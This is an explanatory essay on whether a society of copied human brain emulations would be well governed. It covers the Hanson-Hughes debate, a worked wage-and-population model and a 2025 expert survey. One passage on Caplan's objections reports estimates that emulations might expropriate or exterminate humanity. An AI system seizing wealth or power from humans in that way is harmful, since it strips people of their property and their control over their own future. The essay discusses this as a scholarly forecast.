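# Would a society of emulated minds be well governed? Population limits, shared wealth and variety among copies

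## Emulated minds and the dispute over their government

An emulated mind, or emulation, is software that reproduces the workings of a particular human brain closely enough to think, talk and work as that person did. Nobody has made one. Economists, philosophers and sociologists have argued since the 1990s about how a society of such minds would turn out, mainly because software, unlike people, is easy to copy. Wages, elections, criminal law and welfare payments all rest on the assumption that each person is a single individual who took about twenty years to grow up. Much of the argument goes back to a disagreement between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who sketched such a society in 1994, and James Hughes, a bioethicist at Trinity College in Connecticut who considered the sketch a nightmare and suspected Hanson of recommending it.

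### How an emulation would work

The basic method for emulating a mind has changed little since *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) set it out. Neuroscientists learn how small units of the brain (synapses, cells or clusters of cells) behave, and build a model of each kind of unit that gives its next state from its present state and inputs. They then take one person's brain apart and record every unit, its state and its connections. Finally, a computer runs all the unit models together, using the recorded states and connections. If the unit models are good enough, the emulation should respond to the same inputs with broadly the same behaviour as the original brain.

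Nobody has to understand how the brain as a whole produces thought in order to emulate it. Hanson compares emulation to porting a program, since a programmer who knows the language can move a program to a new machine without knowing how the program works. The first scans would destroy the brain. In a talk on *The Age of Em*, Hanson pointed out that someone would have to persuade the emulation that it was one, because its last memory would be of life as a human.

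*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the word "emulation" for a model that produces the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the brain, at some chosen level of biological detail. It calls a model that only matches the behaviour a simulation. The report's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style very well, but it will most likely invent an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it did not. On the separate question of whether an emulation would feel anything, Hanson replied in 1994 that it would act as if it did, and that many people would therefore believe it.

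### What copying changes

The human whose brain is scanned is the original. Each running instance of the emulation is a copy, and all the copies descended from one original form a clan. To make a copy, a technician reads out the state of one emulation and writes it into new hardware. The two minds are identical at first, with the same memories, debts and friends, but they diverge as their experiences differ. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that this would create problems for "one man, one vote", and asked which copies a court should punish when one commits a crime.

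The same read-out can be stored as a backup. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimates that emulations could afford to save one at least every five minutes of their own experience. A copy with a recent backup loses only a few minutes if its hardware is destroyed, so death and the threat of death mean something different. Backups also create a new kind of victim, because a thief who steals one file can run it a million times. Hanson notes that torturing such a mind need leave no physical evidence.

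Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, from about a million times slower than a human to about a million times faster. A copy running at a thousand times human speed costs about a thousand times as much as one running at human speed and lives through nearly three years in a day. The makeup of the population therefore depends heavily on whether it is measured by number of emulations or by years of experience.

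A copy's subsistence cost is the yearly cost of the hardware, power and cooling that keep it running. Hanson expects this cost to become tiny. In *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007), his published exchange with Hughes, he gave a round figure of one dollar a year. Copies also have no childhood, and a copy of a trained lawyer can start work the afternoon it is made. The population can therefore grow as fast as factories can make computers, if somebody will pay for them.

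### How far the technology has come

Emulated minds are a long way off. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no laboratory has yet recorded the individual activity of more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. Complete maps of the connections between neurons exist only for small animals, chiefly a roundworm with about 300 neurons and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped in such detail is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 percent of the whole. Human checkers had fully corrected the reconstructions of 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells.

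In March 2026 the company Eon Systems showed a virtual fruit fly that walks towards food, stops to groom off dust and eats. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest than press coverage such as The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, which repeated the company's most ambitious terms. The brain model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, but it does not learn and largely lacks hunger and hormones. The team chose by hand how strongly particular neurons steer the body. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs, and the visual input is for now "decorative", with little effect on what the fly does. Eon Systems says the result does not prove that wiring alone is enough to recover the animal's behaviour.

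Philip Shiu, who worked on the fly, is also an author of the 2025 report and holds equity in Eon, as Zanichelli and colleagues disclose on the report's website, so the two accounts are not independent. But an outsider, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault, reached the same conclusion. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), written after a newer fly map had set off a wave of online stunts, he wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". A wiring map gives the number of connections between two neurons but not their exact strength or delay, and the brain model that Eon started from gives every neuron the same settings.

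The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away. The first emulations would also cost far more than a dollar a year. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) estimates that one human emulation at normal speed would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 of today's high-end AI chips. By its central estimate, all the world's AI computing power at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 people. Hanson's cheap copies would therefore require enormous improvements in hardware and software, and arguments that depend on cheap copies do not apply to the first emulations.

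### From an essay to a quarrel

Hanson began the 1994 essay in his first year of graduate study in economics, after nine years in AI research. It appeared in *Extropy*, the magazine of a small movement of technological optimists. He projected that cheap copying would increase the population of emulated minds and lower wages, that most copies would be of the people most willing to work for little, and that total wealth would still rise so much that almost everyone could gain. He advised that politicians under pressure to act should tax emulations and copies and compensate the losers, rather than ban either.

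Ten years later Hughes discussed the essay for two pages in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). He described a mass of copies working for the price of their electricity under a few successful ones, and called it a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson came across the passage only in March 2006 and posted an almost line-by-line rebuttal to the mailing list of the World Transhumanist Association, a group that favours using technology to extend human abilities. He and Hughes argued there into April. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, where Hughes was an editor, printed the messages in June 2007 with closing remarks from both men and comments by the novelist David Brin and the transhumanist writer Giulio Prisco.

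Much of the exchange concerns whether Hanson's essay described a future or advocated it. Hanson called it "mainly a positive, not a normative analysis", meaning that it tried to work out what would happen and made only a few remarks on what anyone ought to do. Hughes did not believe him, because Hanson had promised a dawn in his subtitle, accepted taxes only "at worse" in his abstract, and presented the outcome as profitable for everyone. He thought the essay was about as neutral as Karl Marx's *Das Kapital*, which also describes how the system works, where it must lead and why that will be paradise.

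The essay supports Hanson on the particular charges. It describes no ruling elite, though he remarks that differences in speed and body might make some emulations "gods" beside others. It also proposes redistribution, which Hughes had reported as a dismissal of the idea. Hanson had written nothing about minimum wages or a guaranteed income, and he fairly objected that Hughes was counting silence as opposition. But Hanson also made recommendations in 1994. He argued that delay would make the change more sudden and more unequal, urged researchers to speed up the technology, and suggested that reformers prepare the public to accept it. These recommendations bear on whether governments should be free to slow the transition, as Hughes wanted.

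Hanson's more interesting defence was about method. He said economists begin with the simplest model that captures a situation, which usually includes little regulation. They then add policies one at a time and compare each result with the baseline, counting the costs of monitoring, enforcement and evasion. Using a baseline with little regulation is therefore not an argument against regulation. Hanson added that actual regulation is usually light, and that the further a rule moves people from what they would otherwise do, the more they gain by evading it. The baseline therefore also helps show how strongly a rule would have to be enforced.

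Hughes eventually accepted that Hanson had meant to forecast, but he remained sceptical of a forecast that left out democratic decisions and so assumed that voters would do nothing as their wages vanished. This objection has force against anyone who treats the baseline as the likely future, as Hanson partly does when he remarks that real regulation tends to be light. It has much less force against the baseline as a first step. Brin made a similar point in his comment, where he argued that Hughes had blamed Hanson for the future he described, and that nobody can prescribe for a world before studying how it behaves if left alone. He then asked whether anyone would want to leave it alone, and suggested ways to make rapid copying less rewarding. Prisco doubted that the division into humans and emulations would last. He expected people to merge, split and move between bodies until it made little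 sense, but thought that the first wave would still arrive in a society much like the present one, which would need laws against enslaving copies.

Hanson's later work has the same ambiguity. Writing on Econlib in 2016, the economist Bryan Caplan judged the scenario of *The Age of Em* very bright for biological humans, who would enjoy immense prosperity, but hard "if not hellish" for the emulations, if they are conscious.

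Hughes and Hanson agreed on more than their tone suggests. Hughes conceded that rules which raised wages a great deal would mean far fewer copies, and both thought such rules would need some form of global governance. In his closing remarks, Hughes called the philosopher Nick Bostrom a better model than Hanson, because Bostrom described unattractive futures and then considered ways to prevent them. Bostrom favoured a singleton, which he defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of the world under it. Hughes's examples are a democratic or despotic world state, a very powerful AI and a moral code that binds everyone. He adds that an agency could intervene very little and still be a singleton, so long as nobody could defy it.

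### The assumption that AI is hard

Hanson's projection assumes that emulations will arrive before other kinds of AI reach human ability. In a section of the 1994 essay headed "If A.I. Is Hard", he reasoned that designing intelligence from scratch might be among the hardest tasks people ever take on, so computers as powerful as a brain could exist long before anyone knew how to program them to think like one. Copying an existing brain would avoid that problem. He continued to expect emulations first for decades. *The Age of Em* assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. In the blog post *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he estimated that emulations were roughly a century away and that human-level AI by the usual methods would take centuries at past rates of progress.

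Under this assumption, emulated workers are in demand. If no machine can do a lawyer's work more cheaply, a copied lawyer earns a wage, investors lend money to make more copies, and the population grows.

As of late 2026, emulation is unlikely to arrive before human-level AI. AI systems not built from brain scans already do a wide range of skilled intellectual work, while the closest thing to an emulation is a simulated fly that cannot learn. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* predicts human-level AI within twenty years, probably within five to ten, and a human emulation only afterwards. It estimates that the first human emulation would take about another year even with superintelligent help, because scanning and testing are slow physical work. Hanson allowed for this in 1994, writing that once human-level AI became available at competitive hardware costs, the era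 he described would be over and many of its consequences might no longer apply.

The claims about wages are the most affected. If AI does the lawyer's work for less than a copy's subsistence cost, the copy cannot live by working, and the number of copies will depend on who owns the hardware and whom they choose to support. The claims that depend only on cheap copying are unaffected. A clan can still outvote a town, an owner can still hide copies in a private data centre, and a population that grows as fast as it can obtain computers will still make any fixed grant per head unaffordable. Hanson thought his practical advice, to hold assets and not rely on wages, was the same whichever technology came first.

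### What a judge of such a future has to decide

Judging whether a society of emulations would be well governed requires first projecting how it would develop. In the unregulated case, only cost and willingness limit copying. Hanson expects this case to end in a Malthusian outcome, in which population grows until the wage falls to about the subsistence cost. The term comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that the human population tends to grow until it strains the means of living.

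If that outcome looks bad, the next decision is whether and how to limit copying. Options include a cap on numbers, a tax on copies and a legal minimum wage for copies. Each works only as well as it is enforced, and enforcement has to deal with hidden computers, countries that refuse to take part, and superorganisms, which are groups of related copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

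Hughes wanted wealth redistributed from rich to poor. Hanson replied that people could be human or emulated, rich or poor, and copied many times or few, which makes eight classes, and that it isn't obvious which of them count as the poor. A society might also be prosperous and fair yet consist of a few hundred personalities, each copied a billion times, so anyone judging it has to decide how much variety of minds and values is worth and what to give up for it. Voting raises the same difficulty as wealth, because anyone who can make copies can create more voters.

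People who agree on every projected fact about a society of emulated minds can still disagree about whether it is well governed, because they judge it by different standards. One source of disagreement is the neutral level, the level of well-being at which a life is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it. If most copies live above it, some moral theories count a vast, poor population as a great good, while others count it as a disaster. Another is the possibility that emulations would be super-beneficiaries, beings that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than humans do. If they were, a rule that sends resources wherever they do the most good might leave very little for humans.

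## Projecting numbers, wages and wealth without limits

Hanson builds the unregulated case from an offer to one worker, an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start without them. Hanson thinks she might well agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living. That depends mostly on whether its wages, plus interest on any money it starts with, would cover some minimum standard of living.

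### The loan and the falling wage

If contract lawyers earn well above the lawyer's minimum, her copy can borrow the price of its hardware instead of being given the money, and still think its life worth having after the repayments. The lender could be the lawyer herself or a stranger, and might share some of the risk, as in a joint investment. Real emulations would also have feelings about being copied, and might like the company but dislike the competition. Hanson combines all of this into one figure for each emulation, the lowest expected income at which it is willing to make another copy.

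The lawyer and her copies keep accepting such offers until the wage for contract lawyers has fallen to the lowest she will accept. By then there are more contract lawyers, a large fraction of them are her copies, and many of the people who used to do the work have lost their jobs.

The same process could extend to trades that no emulation has practised, because a copy can borrow to pay for training as well as hardware. Hanson lists several obstacles that would slow it. Early emulations would have poor bodies or none, so he expects janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers. Employers need time to absorb new staff, and most workplaces run at human speed. A large clan of copies might also lack fresh ideas. Only this last obstacle could protect some wages permanently, because people who think differently would stay scarce in creative work.

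Talent would stop earning a premium, because a brilliant mind costs no more to copy than a dull one. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson expects wages to differ mainly because training costs differ. Employers who now economise on lawyers because they are expensive would hire more of them and fewer janitors.

### Why a few willing emulations are enough

Hanson thinks that people's refusal to multiply themselves into poverty would hardly affect wages. Most people would presumably refuse, and he writes that few who would make productive emulations would work at subsistence level today. But suppose three equally good lawyers work in a trade that pays 100, and that Ann won't make copies for less than 60, Ben for less than 20 and Carla for less than 5. Ann stops copying when the wage reaches 60 and Ben when it reaches 20, but Carla can supply as many lawyers as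 clients will hire, so the wage falls to 5, even if a thousand other lawyers refuse to copy themselves at all.

In the conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) described an even simpler case. Some people might let anyone copy them, with a few restrictions, and the copies might do any job for the price of their hardware. Everyone else could then charge only for being better than these free copies.

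Copying stops when almost no capable emulation thinks more copies are worth making at the going wage, or when that wage only just covers a copy's living costs. Given people's current values, Hanson expects reluctance to stop it first. But copying would change which values are common. Lenders would look for capable people who are content with very little, since they are the most likely to repay, and each round of copying would make such people a larger share of the population. He doesn't expect them to live as cheaply as possible. A lineage that pays for rest and training that earn back their cost will outgrow one that doesn't, and a lineage that copies itself for the pleasure of being numerous will run out of money. The subsistence cost should therefore include whatever rest keeps a worker productive.

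The projection does need at least a few capable people who would accept such a life. Employers could make it easier to accept. In the 2012 talk, Hanson described a plumber who is copied a thousand times each morning. Each copy does a two-hour job, then all but one end, and the remaining copy has the rest of the day off. That copy remembers a life of leisure, although the copies together spend nearly all their hours working. Someone who would refuse constant work might agree to this arrangement if they could accept that 999 of their copies end every day.

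### A model with numbers

A small model can illustrate, though not forecast, how far wages, population and wealth could move. Capital here means land, factories, patents and everything else productive except the workers and the hardware they run on, and the amount of it is fixed. Output is proportional to the square root of capital times the square root of labour, so doubling both doubles output, while doubling only the workers raises it by about 41 percent. The original human population counts as 1 and earns a wage of 100. A copy does the same work as a human and has a subsistence cost of 1 a year, including repayments on its hardware.

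With capital fixed, this gives:

output = 200 × √population

wage = 100 ÷ √population

Competing employers end up paying a wage equal to what one more worker would add to output. Workers together receive half of output, and the owners of capital receive the other half. Copying continues as long as a copy earns more than it costs, so it stops when the population reaches 10,000 and the wage falls to 1.

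The last three columns of the table give the yearly income of a human who still works for the going wage and owns an average share of the capital, a hundredth of an average share, or none. These incomes are based on the assumption that humans keep all the capital.

| Population | Wage | Output | Capital income | Average owner | Owner of a hundredth | No capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 200 | 101 | 100 |
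| 4 | 50 | 400 | 200 | 250 | 52 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 20 | 10 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,002 | 52 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 10,001 | 101 | 1 |

Output rises a hundredfold while the wage falls by 99 percent. A questioner at the 2012 talk thought falling wages contradicted rapid growth. Hanson answered that the population grows much faster than wages fall, so the economy as a whole gets richer.

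Bill Woolsey, commenting on Caplan's posts on Econlib (2016), asked why anyone would devote society's resources to housing as many emulations as possible, when emulations don't reproduce as a side effect of something enjoyable. In the model behind the table, nobody needs to want a large population, because each copy adds more to output than it costs to run until the population reaches 10,000, and the owners of capital gain from every one.

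A conspiracy among clans could hold the wage up, but not by much. Hanson claims that a few willing emulations are enough, but adds in a footnote that there must be too many of them to agree effectively to keep wages high. Suppose a single clan supplied all the copies and chose their number to maximise its total earnings after upkeep. It would stop at a population of 2,500 and a wage of 2. If two clans each chose their own numbers and took the other's as given, as in the standard model of a market with few sellers, the wage would be about 1.33. With ten clans it would be about 1.05. The wage would stay near 100 only if a clan had no rivals and cared about income per copy rather than total income.

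Hanson doesn't expect wages to settle exactly at subsistence. *Book review: The Age of Em*, on the blog Bayesian Investor, criticized the book for leaving unclear whether wages would be 1 percent or 50 percent above subsistence. In an unsigned reply, a commenter, apparently Hanson, guessed that 10 percent would be typical. In the model, a wage of 1.1 goes with a population of about 8,300 and a capital income of about 9,100, which differ little from the results at subsistence.

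That 10 percent could matter a great deal to the copies, though, because a copy can retire by slowing down. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2016), in *Book Review: Age of Em*, gave an example in which a year at normal speed costs $100. A copy with $10 in savings could run at a thousandth of normal speed for ten cents a year, and a bond paying 1 percent would cover that forever. If Hanson's guess is right, a copy could save the $10 in one year. But Alexander points out that the retired copy would experience only about a week every twenty years, and its data centre could be blown up within what felt to it like minutes.

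### Owners and non-owners

A human with an average share of the capital ends up fifty times richer and can stop working. A human with no capital can't live on the final wage of 1, which covers a copy's upkeep but not a human body's. If food and shelter cost a human 10 a year, someone who lives by wages alone can no longer afford them once the population passes 100. At that point the economy is ten times its original size and has 99 copies for every human. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson writes that humans without assets, charity, government transfers or a talent for theft are "likely to starve". Caplan agrees, though he disputes most of what he quotes from the book there.

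Hanson's 1994 claim that almost everyone could gain is easier to satisfy than it looks, at least by the end of the projection. Anyone with more than a hundredth of the average share comes out ahead, and someone with exactly a hundredth starts and finishes with an income of 101.

Anyone with less than an average share of capital loses income at first, because their wages fall by more than their capital income rises. The income of someone with a hundredth of an average share drops from 101 to 20 before recovering. How long the recovery takes depends on how quickly the copies multiply, since going from 1 to 10,000 takes a little over thirteen doublings. If the population doubled every month, the small owner would be back to 101 in just over a year. If it doubled every fifteen years, roughly the pace at which Hanson says the world economy grows now, recovery would take two centuries, and people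 would spend their whole lives on reduced incomes. So a slow transition could be worse for small owners than a fast one, unless capital grew enough in the meantime to support their wages.

Hanson's claim also depends on how people hold their wealth and how the law treats loans. At the start a copy earns 100 and costs 1, leaving a surplus of 99. If many emulations compete for few loans, lenders can take most of this surplus, and humans benefit if they own shares in the lenders. Hanson thinks the law must let lenders protect themselves for this to work, for example by refusing to lend to any copy whose clan has deliberately defaulted. He also suggests that people swap part of their future wages for shares in investment funds while those wages are still worth something. He concedes that people might not do this and might then expect politicians to rescue them.

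Wealth would also become more concentrated. Hanson roughly estimated in 2012 that the richest person's share of the world's wealth would rise from 0.02 percent to about 3 percent, partly because emulations need not die and can keep accumulating wealth.

### More capital, and other shares of output

The model's least realistic assumption is that capital is fixed. Suppose capital grows tenfold after the population has reached 10,000. The wage jumps to about 3.2, copying starts again, and it stops at a population of 100,000 with the wage back at 1. Output is then 200,000 and capital income 100,000. Extra capital makes the owners richer and supports more copies, but it raises wages only while factories can produce machines faster than they can produce workers. That has been true throughout the industrial era because nobody can mass-produce workers. Hanson gives this as the main limit on growth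 today, since a worker with twice as many machines isn't twice as productive. Copying removes this limit, but it also removes the scarcity of workers that has kept wages high.

Changing capital's share of output affects the numbers much more. The table keeps the starting wage at 100 and the subsistence cost at 1.

| Capital's share of output | Final population | Final wage | Output, start to end | Capital income, start to end |
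|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1,000,000 | 1 | 150 to 1,500,000 | 50 to 500,000 |
| One half | 10,000 | 1 | 200 to 20,000 | 100 to 10,000 |
| Two thirds | 1,000 | 1 | 300 to 3,000 | 200 to 2,000 |

When capital matters less, each extra worker lowers the wage by less, so the population grows much larger before the wage reaches 1. The final population varies a thousandfold between the top and bottom rows, and the owners' gain ranges from tenfold to ten-thousandfold. The subsistence cost matters too, since halving it quadruples the final population when shares are equal. Any particular projection of the number of copies therefore deserves little trust. The projection that wages fall to about the cost of running a copy is much more reliable, because it doesn't depend on these figures.

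That cost would keep falling. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson uses a formal growth model and finds that a population explosion of machine minds makes consumption per mind fall as fast as computer prices, while the economy grows faster. A copy on half the income isn't necessarily worse off if its hardware costs half as much. The Bayesian Investor review makes the related point that one could just as well describe emulations as rich people with high living expenses.

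### Does demographic history count against Malthus?

Malthus was a poor forecaster of human populations. For two centuries, people in rich countries have got richer and had fewer children. On Econlib, Caplan calls the Malthusian model a "colossal failure for centuries" for biological humans, but he thinks it finally applies once minds can be copied like software. In a comment, Woolsey tends to disagree, arguing that the theory depends on sexual desire producing children whether or not anyone can afford them, and that it stopped applying when people got birth control.

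Hanson argued in 1994 that a few centuries, or about a dozen human generations, is too short for the minority who want very large families to take over. He mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in North America who averaged nine children per family for a century. If a generation takes 28 years, such a group doubles about every 13 years, close to the rate at which the world economy doubles. Humans could therefore reproduce nearly fast enough to keep themselves poor, but very few want to, and their children take decades to grow up.

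Neither restraint carries over well to emulations. A single willing clan can fill a labour market in the time it takes to build the computers, so restraint by the majority would not delay growth. Parents today also mostly pay for their children and get little of the money back, whereas a lender who finances a copy expects a profit. Falling birth rates, though good evidence that people have fewer children than they can afford, are therefore poor evidence of what investors would do with workers who pay for themselves. Norms and laws have held populations far below their physical limits for long periods, but only when nearly everyone followed them.

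### Caplan's and Alexander's objections

Caplan's sharpest objection is to how fast Hanson expects an economy of emulations to grow. Hanson chose a doubling time of one month, mainly because some 3D printers can make about half of their own parts in three days and because each earlier economic era grew far faster than the one before it. On Econlib, Caplan replied that hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning to natural resources, would slow growth, and that he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the present growth rate. Hanson, in *Caplan on Age of Em*, answered that one could have said the same before farming or industry, and that a city or nation that cleared the obstacles first might quickly dominate the rest.

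Caplan is right that the evidence for monthly doubling is thin. A machine that prints half its parts still needs someone to supply the other half and the materials. But slower growth would only delay wages reaching the subsistence cost, not prevent it. The delay matters mainly because it gives voters and governments time to act, which makes Hughes's complaint that the forecast leaves out politics more serious.

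Caplan also doubted that the copies would be free. He expected employers to pick the most docile humans to copy, and asked why owners wouldn't motivate the copies with pain. Hanson replied that research on motivation finds such threats useful only for routine physical work, and that Nazi and Soviet slave labour was not known for its productivity. Caplan answered on Econlib that the research covers workers who can quit, and that Stalin's nuclear scientists built a bomb quickly even though they couldn't. He added that punishment works best when the owner knows exactly what a worker can do, as the owner of a thousand copies of one person would.

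Slavery wouldn't change the final population in the model, because an owner would also keep adding copies until one more produced only enough to cover its upkeep. Hanson said in 2012 that most of his predictions hold with or without slavery. But his argument that the copies' lives would be worth living relies on the lawyer being able to turn the offer down. If she were enslaved, she couldn't, and a low wage would no longer be evidence that anybody finds life at that wage acceptable.

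The two men also disagreed about how long humans would stay rich. Caplan thought humans would own the emulations and therefore everything else. Hanson expected the human share of wealth to shrink slowly, because humans would invest less well and spend more of their returns. Hanson's version seems more likely if the copies are free rather than owned. At a wage of 1.1, the copies have a combined surplus of about 830 a year, compared with a capital income of 9,100, and patient copies who saved that surplus would gradually buy out humans who didn't save.

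Emulations might also take humans' wealth. Caplan calculated that if each generation of emulations had a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humanity, the chance per human year would be about 40 percent, because about a hundred of their generations would fit into a year. Hanson replied that he had offered only a "reasonable hope" that humans would live like retirees, whom nobody robs because that would threaten the legal system everyone relies on. After the two debated in October 2016, Hanson wrote in a comment on Econlib (2016) that he had meant to put the chance of emulations exterminating mankind within a year at 30 percent at most. All these figures are guesses, but a human owner's income of 10,000 depends on the copies respecting the owner's title to it.

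Alexander accepted nearly all of Hanson's economics, including the claim that wages would equal the price of renting hardware, but he thought the copies wouldn't stay human. Employers could give them the equivalent of permanent stimulants, remove their interest in sex, and take control of the reward centres in their brains, until they could think only about their task and wanted nothing else to think about. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that much of what looks like waste is useful. Breaks raise productivity even in motivated workers, people whose minds wander notice hidden problems, and people who get on with their colleagues often do better than people who only do their tasks. He added that Alexander, who wrote long essays on top of a full-time job, was the sort of person employers would want to copy unchanged.

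Hanson's reply is persuasive for jobs like Alexander's but less so for narrow, repetitive ones. Competition would also reward small changes. If an edit let a mind do the same work on 10 percent less hardware, the model's final population would rise by about 23 percent, and unedited copies could no longer cover their costs.

### If machines are cheaper than copies

Alexander also objected that ordinary AI would arrive before emulation, because engineers have usually built machines that do a job before they understood how biology does it. For example, they built aeroplanes before anyone could build a mechanical bird. AI progress since 2016 has favoured his view over Hanson's.

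Suppose an AI worker does a human's job for 0.1 a year, a tenth of what a copy costs. Investors add AI workers until the wage falls to 0.1. The labour force reaches the equivalent of 1,000,000 humans, output is 200,000 and capital income is 100,000. Copies could no longer live on their wages, but the owners of capital could afford to support them. Keeping 10,000 copies running would take about 9 percent of the owners' income, after counting what the copies earned. Human wages would fall even further than in the unregulated case.

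Economists who study advanced AI without emulations reach similar results. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds that once AI can do all economically valuable work, wages converge to what the computing power needed to replace a worker could earn in its best other use. Trammell and Korinek find that full automation would greatly raise growth and cut labour's share of income, but that wages could rise or fall depending on returns to scale, natural resources and the direction of technical change.

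Human wages could stay high if computing power were scarce and valuable, since replacing a human would then be expensive. That wouldn't help a copy, which has to rent the same computing power to exist. Copies could still find paid work where customers specifically want a human mind, and Restrepo allows that humans may keep some work that growth doesn't depend on. Wages may also rise before they fall. In Hanson's growth model, machines at first take over only the few jobs they do best and make everyone else more productive, and wages fall only once machines do most jobs.

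### What experts expected in 2025

*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) is the closest thing to a survey of expert opinion on these numbers. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad questioned 67 people, including digital minds researchers, AI researchers, philosophers and forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked respondents to count only those with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. The median respondent gave such minds a 90 percent chance of being possible in principle, a 50 percent chance of existing by 2050 and a 65 percent chance of existing by 2100.

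Few respondents expected digital minds to arrive by Hanson's route. They gave brain simulations a median chance of 15 percent of being the first digital minds, against 50 percent for machine learning systems, although they rated brain simulations the most likely to be capable of experience in principle (a median of 88 percent, against 70 percent for machine learning systems). They gave a median chance of 27.5 percent that digital minds would arrive before AI that matches humans at almost all economically valuable tasks.

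Caviola and Saad's survey respondents expected a population explosion. They were asked to assume that the first digital mind is a machine learning system created by 2040, and to estimate how long digital minds would take to match the combined welfare capacity of a given number of humans. The median answers were one year for a thousand humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. Growing from a billion to a trillion in five years means doubling every six months, which is slower than Hanson's one month but about thirty times faster than the world economy grows now. A minority expected far slower growth, which raised the mean time to reach a trillion to nearly 500 years, even leaving out those who answered "never".

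If each of those trillion digital minds did one human's work, and the original population of 1 represented eight billion people, the model's population would be about 126 and its wage about 9. A human with a hundredth of the average capital would be near the bottom of the trough ten years after the first digital mind. The comparison is loose because the survey was about capacity for welfare, not work or wages, and many of those minds might have no job that a human could do.

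The respondents' reasons overlap with the arguments about emulations. They expected rapid growth because digital minds would be cheap to copy, and because anyone with enough computing power to create one could probably run many. They said growth could be slowed by energy constraints, regulation or a lack of demand for such minds, the last of which is close to Woolsey's doubt. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds likely or important, since most had some connection to communities that take the idea seriously. Respondents also often hedged their answers about speed, and one called their answer probably the most speculative so far.

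Fifty-two respondents rated whether the welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative overall ten years after the first one. Their median answer was slightly positive, at 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, but about a fifth expected it to be negative. Respondents' reasons for pessimism included the possibility that digital minds would do monotonous work and have no say over their own lives.

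## Deciding whether and how to limit copying

Without limits, the model's population grows to 10,000 times its starting size, and nearly all of them are copies who earn just enough to pay for their hardware. Hughes thought governments should step in long before that. In his published exchange with Hanson, he argued that reproductive rights have to be balanced against others, such as the rights to life and liberty. He cited Aubrey de Grey, an advocate of life extension who expects people with unlimited lifespans to need limits on reproduction. Hughes thought emulation and space travel would only postpone that need. He also held that only existing people have rights. On this view, a rule against making another copy restricts only whoever wanted to make it.

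Hanson replied that the only way to keep wages far above the cost of running a copy is to prevent most copies from existing. In the model, a wage of 10 goes with a population of 100, or 99 copies per human instead of 9,999. Those 99 earn ten times as much, but the other 9,900 never run. Hanson was inclined to count the missing copies as a loss, because he thinks creating a life worth living is good, but he added that this need not be decisive.

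Hughes didn't accept the arithmetic at first. Governments have raised human wages with safety laws, taxes and minimum wages, so he asked why population control would be the only way to raise wages for copies. The answer is that the number of human workers responds slowly. A minimum wage for human cleaners doesn't affect the number of adults for about twenty years. The number of copies can change as fast as factories build computers, so anything that makes copies more expensive to employ soon reduces their number. Hughes came to agree, and compared such rules to compulsory schooling, which made children more like a luxury than a source of cheap labour and so gave parents less economic reason to have them.

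After that, they differed mainly over how strict a limit could be. Hanson found it hard to imagine any government holding wages above ten times their unregulated level, because the temptation to cheat would be too strong. This is only a guess, but it corresponds to a wage of 10 in the model.

Voluntary restraint wouldn't have the same effect as a legal limit, because a few clans willing to copy themselves can fill the market. People who limit their own copying could still profit. *Racing toward the spike* (Broderick, 2004) quotes Hanson as saying that they might turn a nest egg into "fabulous wealth".

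In his comment on the debate, Brin expected minds that live by copying themselves to consider copying moral, and to consider it immoral for the humans who own the computers to stop them. If he is right, a limit would be much easier to introduce before the most eager copiers make up most of the population.

### Reproductive freedom for minds that can be copied

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) imagine that humans could have a baby every few minutes by feeding garden waste into a reactor. They expect that societies would then restrict how fast people could reproduce, because a few enthusiasts could otherwise bankrupt any welfare system. Prospective parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or apply for a permit under a quota. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if such rules would be acceptable for these humans, similar rules may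 be acceptable for digital minds that can reproduce as quickly. The rules need not be discriminatory, because they would be based on the speed of reproduction rather than on what the mind is made of.

The analogy fits emulations imperfectly. Unlike a baby, who needs years of expensive care, a copied lawyer can support herself immediately. A million copies of her wouldn't bankrupt anyone unless each was entitled to more than she earned, for example through a basic income. But if AI does most work for less than a copy costs, as now seems likely, every new copy would need someone to support it, and the analogy would fit much better.

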